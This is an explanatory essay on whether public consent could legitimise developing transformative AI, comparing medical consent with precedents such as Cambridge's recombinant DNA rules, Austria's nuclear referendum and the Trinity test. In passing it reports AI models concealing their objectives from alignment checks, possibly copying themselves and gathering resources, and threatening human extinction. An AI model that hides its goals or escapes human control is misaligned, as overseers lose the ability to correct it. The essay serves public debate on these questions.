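# Can democratic consent legitimise the development of transformative AI?

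## What would it mean for the public to consent to transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Private companies are trying to build it. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. The leading American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Their researchers also talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some of them think the work could end in human extinction. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people want,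 wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Computer-security specialists who spoke to Hall for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) were calmer about the recent break-ins by AI agents, which look to them like a faster version of an old problem.

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to build and how fast. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but the standards are voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Basu describes the pact as self-regulation made official (*Trump's AI "constitution"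 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Congress has not settled whether it should be involved. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, says that laboratories can slow down if they want to and don't need the government to tell them, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wants Congress to act at once (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). By 19 November, a bipartisan group in the House had produced only an outline of a bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

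### Consent in medicine

Critics of the development of transformative AI often say that the public never consented to it. Consent has its most exact meaning in medical ethics.

Consent in medicine has a fixed structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry *Informed Consent*. One person agrees to another person's doing something to them, under a certain description. Consent is specific, so a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to be touched for any other purpose. It must also be informed (the patient has heard and understands the relevant facts) and voluntary, and the patient must be capable of making the decision. Consent is also revocable. If a capable adult refuses a substantial intervention, the doctors may not go ahead, even if they recommend it, other people would benefit, and the patient has already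 said yes several times. For example, they must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even though the patient may die as a result. The main exception is severe danger to third parties.

Refusal does not have to meet the same standard as consent, though. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because they plainly misunderstand the facts. Consent based on such a mistake would not count as informed, but *Informed Consent* points out that current practice still forbids staff to strap the patient down and operate. If the same rule held for AI, developers could not dismiss a public refusal on the ground that the public had misunderstood the technology.

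Consent also has a limited scope. People have a veto over what others do to their bodies and in their private sphere, but no general veto over whatever affects them. A patient on a transplant list, for example, cannot demand the next organ, however much their health depends on it. Building an AI model touches nobody's body, but it may expose everybody to a risk of death. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses a taxi ride to show why that might require permission. A drawbridge has begun to lift, and the driver asks the family in the back whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström objects that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faces a similar choice and has asked few or none of the eight billion people who would share the risk. A risk of being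 killed seems much closer to surgery than a change in the job market does, so the medical model of consent fits the fear of extinction better than the fear of upheaval.

Of the separate conditions for consent, disclosure has gone furthest, because securities law required Anthropic to tell investors what could go wrong when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its filing gives 93 of 335 pages to risk factors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that these include a warning that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.) A market strategist told Ortutay that such disclosure lets people understand the risks and decide whether to take part. That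 comes close to informed consent, but investors who object to the risk of extinction can only decline to buy the shares. They would still face the risk, as would everyone else, and people who were not offered shares did not get even that choice.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also discloses in the filing that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned (whether they pursue the goals their makers intend) "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. This kind of uncertainty does not rule out consent. Volunteers can validly consent to trials of drugs whose side effects are not yet known, as long as the researchers tell them about the uncertainty.

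Specificity and revocability are harder to achieve. Consent to one model does not cover its successor, which may have abilities that no one foresaw. A public that agreed to "AI" in general would be like a patient who agreed to "treatment" without knowing which one. A patient can also stop a course of drugs halfway through, but can withdraw consent to an amputation only before the surgeon cuts. Similarly, the public could withdraw its consent to AI only until systems had slipped out of human control, and no one can say in advance when that would happen.

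### Actual, tacit, hypothetical and collective consent

A person gives actual consent by agreeing to a particular thing at a particular time, as a patient does by signing a hospital form. Nobody has gathered anything like this for transformative AI.

Tacit consent is agreement that people give through silence or conduct. If a committee chair proposes to finish at six unless anyone objects, and no one speaks, the silence counts as consent because everyone heard the proposal, knew that silence would be taken as a yes, and could easily have objected. The popularity of chatbots meets none of these conditions, so it is not tacit consent to their makers' plans. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has heard no proposal about superintelligence and could not stop its development by cancelling their subscription. Daly describes a milder case, choosing freely which stories to read on a screen without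 knowing why those stories had appeared there. People who have never used a chatbot have not even done anything that could be interpreted as consent.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give if they were informed and reasonable, whether or not they have given it. For example, surgeons operate on an unconscious woman with internal bleeding because she would surely agree if she could. Kant tied respect for persons to treating them only in ways to which they could possibly or rationally consent, which *Informed Consent* distinguishes from what they have actually agreed to.

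Arguments about AI often slide between actual and hypothetical consent. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, writes of the race to build human-level AI: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." The first half is about actual consent and is easy to check, but the second is about what people would do and needs quite different evidence. Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits comes close to a claim about consent, since it concerns a trade that sensible people ought to take. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes the remark and answers that the vast majority would refuse the trade if they had any say. Polls are only partly relevant to that dispute, because they record what people think now, not what they would think if they knew the facts. Resting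 the case for AI on hypothetical consent raises a further difficulty, because the public can be asked. The surgeons may guess at the woman's wishes while she is unconscious, but they have to ask her once she wakes up.

Collective consent is agreement given on behalf of a whole group through a procedure such as a vote, and it binds the members who disagree. If the owners in a block of flats vote by fourteen to six to replace the lift, the six must pay their share, although they have not consented to the new lift in the medical sense. At most they accepted the voting rule when they bought their flats. Most proposals for public consent to AI are of the collective kind. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, for example, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both laboratories and national governments. In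 a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and give a judgement. The result would also apply to everyone who was not chosen.

### The right to decide and the right decision

Suppose an elected town council gives proper notice, holds an open debate and then votes to stop treating the drinking water to save money. The council had the right to make that decision, even though it chose wrongly. A family that falls ill can fairly complain about what the council decided, but not that the council was the one to decide. Now suppose a rich resident bribes the operator of the waterworks to install a better filter. The water improves, but the resident had no right to decide for the town.

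Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide, while permissibility is whether an act is morally allowed, whoever decides on it. The council had legitimacy but did something impermissible, and the filter episode shows that a good result does not give a decision-maker the right to decide. Austin's objection that nobody elected Altman is about legitimacy, and it would stand even if every one of Altman's decisions turned out well. The complaint that a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is far too high is about permissibility, so it applies equally to a company, a president or a world parliament.

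Legitimacy and permissibility are separate questions, but some philosophers treat legitimacy as one of several conditions of permissibility. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Lazar argues that a new relation of power is permissible, all things considered, only if those who hold the power have proper authority and use it through legitimate procedures. Justified aims are not enough, because such power strains individual liberty, equal standing and collective self-determination even when its results are good. Lazar is writing about systems that already govern people, such as risk scores that inform bail decisions and algorithms that filter online speech. The argument applies to building a model only if the builders are already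 exercising power over the rest of us, which is plausible when the technology might remake every trade or kill everyone.

### The necessity, sufficiency and impossibility claims

The necessity claim is that developing transformative AI is wrong without public consent. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, bluntly accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology unilaterally, without the consent of the people. Häggström holds that proceeding without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone even if no catastrophe follows, since success alone would upend the labour market and every other part of society. Daly notes that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make the key decisions about AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, insists in a reply that Lovely quotes on "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic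 processes". These statements fall short of the necessity claim, because a public can govern a technology that it never agreed to have.

The sufficiency claim is that public consent would make the development of transformative AI acceptable. It fits naturally with the complaint that no one voted for this, because a vote would resolve that complaint, though it might not remove the danger.

The impossibility claim is that no such consent can be given. Häggström takes the main argument for it from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every person has a veto, any project that affects large numbers of people will stop, and so will the kind of technological progress that has made societies rich. Without a veto, some people will bear the effects with no way to opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then a mistake to speak of informed consent at all.

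A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the other two. Someone who accepts only the necessity claim thinks that the public can consent and that developers must wait until it does, but that consent could never justify a serious chance of extinction. Similarly, a surgeon needs the patient's agreement but must still refuse to perform a dangerous and useless operation on a willing patient. Someone who accepts only the sufficiency claim thinks that a fair vote would make development legitimate, but that something else, such as strong proof of safety, could do so too. In the same way, a farmer's permission makes it acceptable to cross a field, but so does the need to escape a fire. Someone who accepts only the impossibility claim thinks that talk of humanity's consent is confused. They would judge AI by its likely harms and benefits, would not condemn it for lacking a consent that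 no technology could have, and would treat a referendum result as one more fact about public opinion.

Together, the necessity claim and the impossibility claim imply a permanent ban, since development would be wrong without consent that nobody can obtain. Häggström seems at first to be heading towards this conclusion, but he avoids it because he has a different kind of consent in mind for each claim. He thinks the individual informed consent used in medicine is unworkable for society-wide engineering. He demands collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met. If consent means a veto for every living person, the impossibility claim is very hard to deny. The claim is much weaker if a majority vote is enough, but then defenders of consent have to explain why people who voted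 no should count as having agreed.

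## Did anyone consent to earlier world-changing technologies?

When people complain that nobody voted for AI, a common reply is that nobody voted for the steam engine either. People have changed one another's lives with inventions for thousands of years, mostly without asking, and few of us wish they had stopped. If those inventors did nothing wrong, AI companies may not need permission either.

On 21 June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, joined a debate in the comments on Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), an essay on legal rights for AI systems. Greenblatt wrote that a substantial risk of violent disempowerment "could be acceptable" if people broadly consented to it in return for the benefits of AI, but he doubted that they had. Barnett, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, replied the same day that consent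 makes sense when individuals agree to specific circumstances, but less sense for society as a whole. He asked whether society had consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution. Barnett thinks collective consent to such changes is neither meaningful nor achievable, and would instead weigh their benefits against their drawbacks.

Zvi Mowshowitz signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until, among other things, there is strong public buy-in. In a comment under his post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a reader asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met that test, and suspected it was an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever.

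Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Farming, printing, the steam engine and the smartphone changed the world, and nobody obtained the consent of the people whose lives they changed.
2. It was nonetheless permissible to develop and spread these technologies.
3. So a lack of consent does not by itself make it wrong to develop a world-changing technology.
4. AI does not differ from those technologies in any way that makes consent more important.
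5. So a lack of consent does not make it wrong to develop AI.

If the argument works, it defeats the necessity claim, but it doesn't show that AI is acceptable. Someone could accept every step and still want to ban AI as too dangerous, just as an engineer can condemn a badly built bridge without thinking that every driver should have voted on it.

The argument's defenders also usually cite more history than they need. A single permissible invention that nobody consented to would establish step 3. The reader's claim that no technology has ever had public buy-in supports a different conclusion, that demanding buy-in for AI amounts to demanding a ban. To answer that, critics of AI companies need examples of people who asked for the public's consent and were then able to go ahead.

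### The people who lost

Farming is the biggest change on the list and the hardest to call permissible. Societies that grew crops could feed full-time warriors. As the columnist Matthew Yglesias describes it, they could then push hunter-gatherers off good land by killing or enslaving anyone who wanted to stay. In a separate essay, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett grants that violence, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures, and that for those people it was the end of their world. Barnett is still glad that our ancestors accepted the trade-off.

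But a trade needs someone who gives up one thing to get another, and the people who gained from farming were mostly not the people whom farmers killed. The farmers' descendants may be glad of the result, but they cannot forgive the killing on the victims' behalf. Replying to critics, Barnett rejects the view, which Jared Diamond made famous, that agriculture was the worst mistake in human history. Barnett may well be right about how things turned out. The planting itself wronged nobody, but farmers who killed the people on neighbouring land acted wrongly at the time, however many people their wheat later fed.

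The earnings of handloom weavers in northern England fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century, as too many workers crowded into the trade and power looms then took it over. In 1808 the weavers petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, but the House of Commons turned them down. After 1812, knitters in the Midlands who smashed the new machines could be hanged. Parliament did make decisions about these technologies, but very few of the workers could vote for its members.

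Even so, the owners of the power looms may have done nothing wrong. If a new baker sells better bread and the old baker goes out of business, the new baker has not wronged anyone, because nobody has a right to keep their customers. On this view, manufacturers did not need the weavers' permission, although Parliament may have owed the weavers help that it refused to give.

Competition, then, does not require the loser's consent, but violence does. The printing press and the smartphone mostly put people out of business through competition, so they are better examples for the argument than farming. Much of the upheaval that people expect from AI would also come from competition. A translator who loses work to a chatbot is in the weavers' position, and can reasonably ask for help but probably not for a veto. The risk of extinction is different because, although AI developers do not intend to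 kill anyone, a person who dies because of a machine that someone else built suffers a much greater harm than lost business.

### Does using a technology count as consent?

Some defenders of AI companies think the public consented to the smartphone by buying it, and is now consenting to AI in the same way. Nobody forced people to sign up for chatbots. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026 and passed a billion monthly users in June, according to Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. A purchase may even be better evidence of consent than a vote, since a buyer gives up money while a voter can tick a box without much thought.

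These figures show that a great many people find chatbots useful. They are weaker evidence that people like what chatbots are doing to the world, because each person's decision depends on what others have already done. Suppose a mother would rather not own a smartphone, but she buys one because her son's school announces changes of plan in a messaging group and the station car park takes payment only through an app. She chose the phone freely in one sense, but she couldn't choose what she wanted, which was to live in a town where she didn't need one. A copywriter whose rivals use AI to produce twice as much may likewise subscribe out of enthusiasm or out of fear of losing clients, and sales figures can't show which.

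A purchase also commits only the buyer. Someone who buys fireworks can accept the risk of injuring himself, but not the risk of a fire on his neighbour's behalf. If advanced AI endangers everyone, a billion users could not consent for the other seven billion people. Users do not tacitly consent to superintelligence by subscribing, even for themselves. Their subscriptions may help fund the work, but people can pay for something without authorising it, as taxpayers do when they fund wars they voted against.

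The number of users also affects whether the public can be consulted. The proposal in Noema is to hold a global public consultation through the chatbots themselves, on the ground that no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. Whether or not AI companies should be trusted to put the questions, nobody could have done anything similar for earlier technologies. Farming began before writing existed and spread over thousands of years without anyone deciding to introduce it to the world, so nobody was in a position to ask for consent or collect the answers. This makes it a poor precedent for companies that have announced what they want to build and can quickly send a message to a billion people.

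### How AI differs from earlier technologies

Step 4 of the argument, that AI does not differ in any way that makes consent more important, has serious defenders. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes the view of two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that AI is a general-purpose technology in the same line as electricity, the car and the internet. If they are right, there is no more reason to hold a referendum on AI than there was to hold one on the car. (There were plenty of votes about cars, of course, on matters such as speed limits and licences, but they came after people had started driving.)

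Transformative AI may change the world faster than earlier technologies did. The R Street Institute points out that an English day labourer born in 1760 might have died in 1820 having heard of steam engines but still digging ditches. Barnett quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. The industrial revolution also raised growth roughly tenfold, from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent after 1850. Another tenfold increase from today's rate would mean growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, enough to more than double the world economy within four years. Barnett does not expect AI of this kind until around 2045.

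Slow change gave people some control even though nobody had asked for their consent at the start. Over several generations, British workers formed unions, won the vote and pressed for laws on factory hours. They could not have prevented the industrial revolution, but they had time to change its terms. If the economy doubled within four years, the whole change could happen between one election and the next, and people would have much more reason to want a say beforehand.

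AI is less unusual in being hard to reverse. Farming fed more people than hunting could, so within a few generations a farming society could not have gone back without mass starvation, and nobody has uninvented printing. Opting out was somewhat easier, at least for people who lived in the right place. According to Yglesias, nomads kept their way of life for a long time in deserts, in the Arctic and on the Eurasian steppe because crops would not grow there. People who dislike chatbots can refuse to use them, and could perhaps found communities without them, as the Amish have done with cars, but nobody could escape an AI able to kill everyone by moving away.

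That worst case is the strongest reason to reject step 4. Earlier societies could often manage without getting permission because they could learn from accidents. After boiler explosions killed passengers on American steamboats, Congress introduced inspections in 1838 and stricter rules in 1852. The passengers who died had not agreed to serve as a lesson, but other people survived to learn from their deaths and tighten the rules, which nobody could do after human extinction.

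Barnett argues in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* that even the threat of ending the world is not really new, because major technologies have always destroyed what some people thought of as the world. A tribe of hunter-gatherers could have seen farming as a threat to everything that mattered, yet the wider world went on without them. Barnett thinks equating the end of the human species with the end of the world may one day seem just as narrow, if AI systems live on with relationships and discoveries of their own.

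Barnett's farming analogy does not help to show that consent is unnecessary. If farmers threatened everything a tribe cared about, the tribe had an overwhelming claim to be asked, and the farmers wronged them by ignoring it. The analogy makes AI resemble the one case on the list where going ahead without consent was plainly unjust. Barnett also concedes in a later exchange that humanity as a whole is not making this trade: "only a small number of people are."

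The same essay contains a better argument against asking, which is that delay does harm. Barnett compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, since so many other advances would depend on it. The strength of this argument depends partly on how long asking takes and how often the answer is no. There is some evidence on both points, because people have sometimes sought permission for a new technology before using it.

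### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried they might create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 many agreed to postpone certain experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, based largely on those discussions. Experts did nearly all of this among themselves.

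Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at P3, the second-strictest of four levels of physical containment. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that the university announced a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned renovating space for research but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Then another paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, called hearings.

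On 7 July 1976 the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had campaigned on the issue, reported at the time in *Current Opinion* that the moratorium covered only experiments at the two strictest containment levels, but Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

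The council also set up a review board of local residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. None had experience of biology research. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and, like a jury, heard arguments from both sides. They also required scientists to show beyond all reasonable doubt that the research was safe for the city. The board still unanimously supported letting it continue, with more precautions than the NIH required.

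Vellucci still wanted a total ban. The council rejected it on 7 February 1977, then adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. Vellucci grudgingly voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous class of experiments in the city. Laboratories had to check whether engineered organisms survived in their workers' bodies, as far as the available technology allowed, and each institution's safety committee had to include someone from the community with no ties to the institution. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their premises.

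Some scientists resented this. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained to the administration at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the city was forbidding work that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their new laboratory was ready. But the rules did not keep the biotechnology industry away. In 1980, Biogen chose Cambridge for its American site because the rules there were strict but settled. One of its executives said that "the battle" had already been fought there, while surrounding communities remained uncertain. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after meeting angry residents. By 2024, Scheffler counts, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology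 in the world.

The rules did not prevent that cluster from forming, though they did not create it by themselves, since Biogen badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Cambridge residents delayed a new technology for about six months while they looked into it, then let most of it go ahead. So a demand for public approval does not always amount to a ban, contrary to what the commenter on Mowshowitz's post suspected.

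However, the board considered only whether certain laboratories were safe, a much narrower question than the one about AI. It treated the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its remit. It could also speak only for Cambridge. The chair of Harvard's own biohazards committee had remarked that if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world", but nobody had consulted people elsewhere. The council also couldn't stop the research from moving. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who supported the new rules, predicting that scientists barred from their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped to found Biogen, took some experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delay.

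### Austria's unused nuclear power station

Austrians voted directly on nuclear power in 1978, but by then their first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was already finished. It had every permit it needed, according to *Austria’s 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, an account by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE. Protests had been growing since 1974. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, strongly favoured the plant but could not win support in parliament from members of the main opposition party, so he put its opening to a public vote.

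On 5 November, 50.47 percent of voters voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes on a turnout of 64 percent, according to the House of Austrian History's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*. The government accepted the result, and in December parliament banned the use of nuclear energy. The plant never produced any power. It had cost 14 billion schillings (about €1.02 billion) by the time its owners gave up on it in 1985, according to the plant's own *After the Referendum*.

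The vote is the clearest case of a public that could really refuse, but it also shows the disadvantage of waiting to ask until the plant was built. PLAGE recalls that the strongest argument for opening the plant was that the country could not waste all that money. Voters had to decide whether to throw away a finished power station as well as whether they wanted nuclear power. Companies that spend vast sums on AI before anyone consults the public are putting future voters under the same kind of pressure, even if they do not mean to.

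The result is hard to read as a judgement on nuclear power because some people may have been voting against the chancellor. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the main opposition party turned against the plant practically overnight. In reply, PLAGE cites a survey of 1,500 Austrians from the summer of 1980, which found 52.5 percent still opposed to opening Zwentendorf. PLAGE has an obvious interest in the matter, but the poll suggests that the original no vote was more than a protest against Kreisky.

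The losing side was also very large and included many of the people who lived closest to the plant. Lower Austria, the state where it stands, narrowly voted yes, while 84 percent of voters in Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, voted no. Austrians could refuse only their own reactor, and when a Soviet one exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, the fallout reached Austria. A country that voted against superintelligence would be in much the same position if another country built it.

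### Gene editing and geoengineering

Consent is especially awkward for heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants may inherit, because the people most affected do not exist yet. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organisers concluded that any clinical use would be irresponsible at that point, as the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalls. They first wanted the safety questions answered and "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They had in mind the encouraging example of recombinant DNA, which the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) mentions among technologies for which involving a range of interested groups had led to solutions.

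The organisers did not settle how to tell when society had reached a consensus, or which society's consensus would count. They recognised that each nation has the authority to make its own rules, although the human genome belongs to all nations (*On Human Gene Editing*, Issues in Science and Technology). Unlike Cambridge's council, which could close a laboratory, the summit could only appeal to scientists and governments.

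In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. There was no societal consensus in favour of this, and most of his colleagues were appalled. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The second summit was about to open in Hong Kong when the news broke. Its organisers condemned what he had done but also thought it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials.

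Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company, is testing its gene-repair technology on cells and hopes to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Success would answer the question about safety, but society's agreement is a separate condition that laboratory tests cannot establish. The history of gene editing suggests that a call for consensus can delay most researchers, because they care about their reputations and obey the law, but it did not stop one who was determined to go ahead.

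A small experiment in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, ended because people objected to what might follow from it. Scientists at Harvard planned SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust some twenty kilometres above the ground. They wanted to study how such particles behave, since a far larger quantity might cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The experiment itself posed almost no physical danger. In 2021 they intended to test the equipment over northern Sweden without releasing anything.

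The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups. They worried about the technology the research might lead to and complained that nobody had consulted them. An advisory committee set up by Harvard recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

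No public body voted on SCoPEx, so it is hard to say whether the public refused it. A few organisations objected, a committee took them seriously, and the researchers eventually moved on to other work. Defenders of free research could fairly complain that a handful of people blocked a harmless experiment on everyone else's behalf. The Saami Council claimed a say at the research stage, before there was any technology to deploy, and critics of AI companies would like the public to have the same say over superintelligence. The case also shows that an informal system badly disadvantages people who ask for approval. In 2022, while Harvard's balloon stayed on the ground, a startup called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking anyone's approval. The Mexican government announced a ban the following January, after the launches.

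### The Trinity test

Nobody in Cambridge, Austria or Sweden had to decide whether to accept a risk to all of humanity. The closest precedent for that is Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, which the United States carried out in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Some physicists on the project had wondered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, but three of them examined the problem more closely because so much was at stake. In a report dated 1946, they confirmed that the danger seemed remote. But as Häggström points out, they ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

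The project's leaders went ahead without asking the public, which did not know that the bomb existed. Häggström sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's release of its model GPT-4 in 2023. In the accompanying report, the company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The stakes were surely much lower than at Trinity, since hardly anyone thought that GPT-4 could take over the world, but in both cases the people who wanted to proceed decided whether the remaining doubt should stop them.

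Trinity went ahead without consent despite a suspected risk of extinction, but it supports developing AI without consent only if the test was permissible. The best defence is that the country was at war and could not have held a public debate without revealing the bomb to its enemies. AI companies do not have that excuse, because they already describe their plans in public and sell shares to fund them. We now know that the physicists were right and the test could not have ignited the atmosphere. That does not justify the test, because they were not certain of this when they exposed everyone on Earth to the chance that they were wrong.

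## Why do some say the public must decide before it is built?

AI companies, unlike the leaders of the Trinity project, could ask the public before they go ahead, and some critics say they must wait until the public agrees. This is the necessity claim, and people hold it for three reasons. Some think a society of equals should make such a large decision together. Some object to the power that a few companies would gain. Others say it is wrong to endanger people without asking them. The differences matter because engineers who proved that AI was perfectly safe would answer only the objection about danger.

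### A decision for equals

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal (2024) write that public debate has dealt only with guardrails, meaning rules that limit the harm AI does. Lazar is a philosopher who holds that new power needs proper authority as well as good aims, and Pascal is a former adviser in Joe Biden's White House. Their complaint is like that of villagers who are asked where to put the footpaths around a new reservoir, but not whether they want the reservoir. They think guardrails are necessary but also want "a democratic greenlight", which means the public would first have to decide explicitly that it wanted the technology at all.

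Lazar and Pascal define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a computer system that can perform any mental task at least as well as the median human. They start from the idea that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. AGI could change the economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. Building it is a choice, not an inevitability, and at the moment a few employees of even fewer companies are making that choice, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic".

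The claim that the public must decide first is less evident than its proponents suggest, because a large effect on society does not by itself give everyone a vote. The contraceptive pill changed marriage, work and family life across much of the world, yet its inventors did not need a majority's permission to develop it, and few people today would say that women needed such permission to take it.

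Lazar and Pascal argue more convincingly that AGI might take away people's ability to make later decisions together. If it is better than humans at most mental tasks, it will probably be better at designing rules and running public services, and people will be tempted to let it. Clubs and schools might hand over their administration first, followed by government agencies. Eventually people might let the system choose a society's priorities as well as carry them out. This could happen without any machine rebelling. Keeping a human nominally in charge would not help much, because decades of experience with automation suggest that people who supervise a machine often fail to step in at the critical moment.

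On this view, building AGI is like dissolving a parliament, which only the people could have the right to do. The argument applies even to an AI that never harms anyone or disobeys an order. But it depends on a prediction that people will give up governing themselves, and they might instead use AI for advice and keep the final say. If the prediction is wrong, the case for a vote rests on the size of the change, which is a weak basis, as the example of the pill shows.

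Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning, which has stayed off the market, as evidence that societies can refuse a technology. But few companies stood to make much money from cloning people, so it was far easier to stop than transformative AI would be.

### The power of a few companies

Some critics of AI companies fear that everyone will end up in the position of a tenant whose kind landlord could evict her at a day's notice. He has never threatened her, but she still thinks twice before complaining about the damp, because her home depends on his goodwill.

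Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, says the public must decide before transformative AI is built. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Aguirre (2025) warns in *Keep the Future Human* that a handful of giant companies could absorb so much of the economy into their AI systems that most people would lose what power they have. Those companies might then take over governments or be taken over by them. Aguirre thinks many of the risks would remain even if engineers learned to make advanced AI reliably do what humans want.

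A dispute between Anthropic and the American military is a small example of this dependence. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape the values of its model Claude. Abiri, a law professor, admires the document but complains that it leaves the decisions to Anthropic. In February, the Department of Defense demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Abiri gives the company credit for resisting, but thinks that whether AI may pick bombing targets should be settled by legislatures and treaties rather than depend on one chief executive's courage.

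In 2023 Anthropic asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to suggest principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of their list overlapped with the company's own. A model that researchers trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on the company's, and performed equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri criticises Anthropic's 2026 constitution for not mentioning the experiment. The participants could suggest how a chatbot should behave, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful models.

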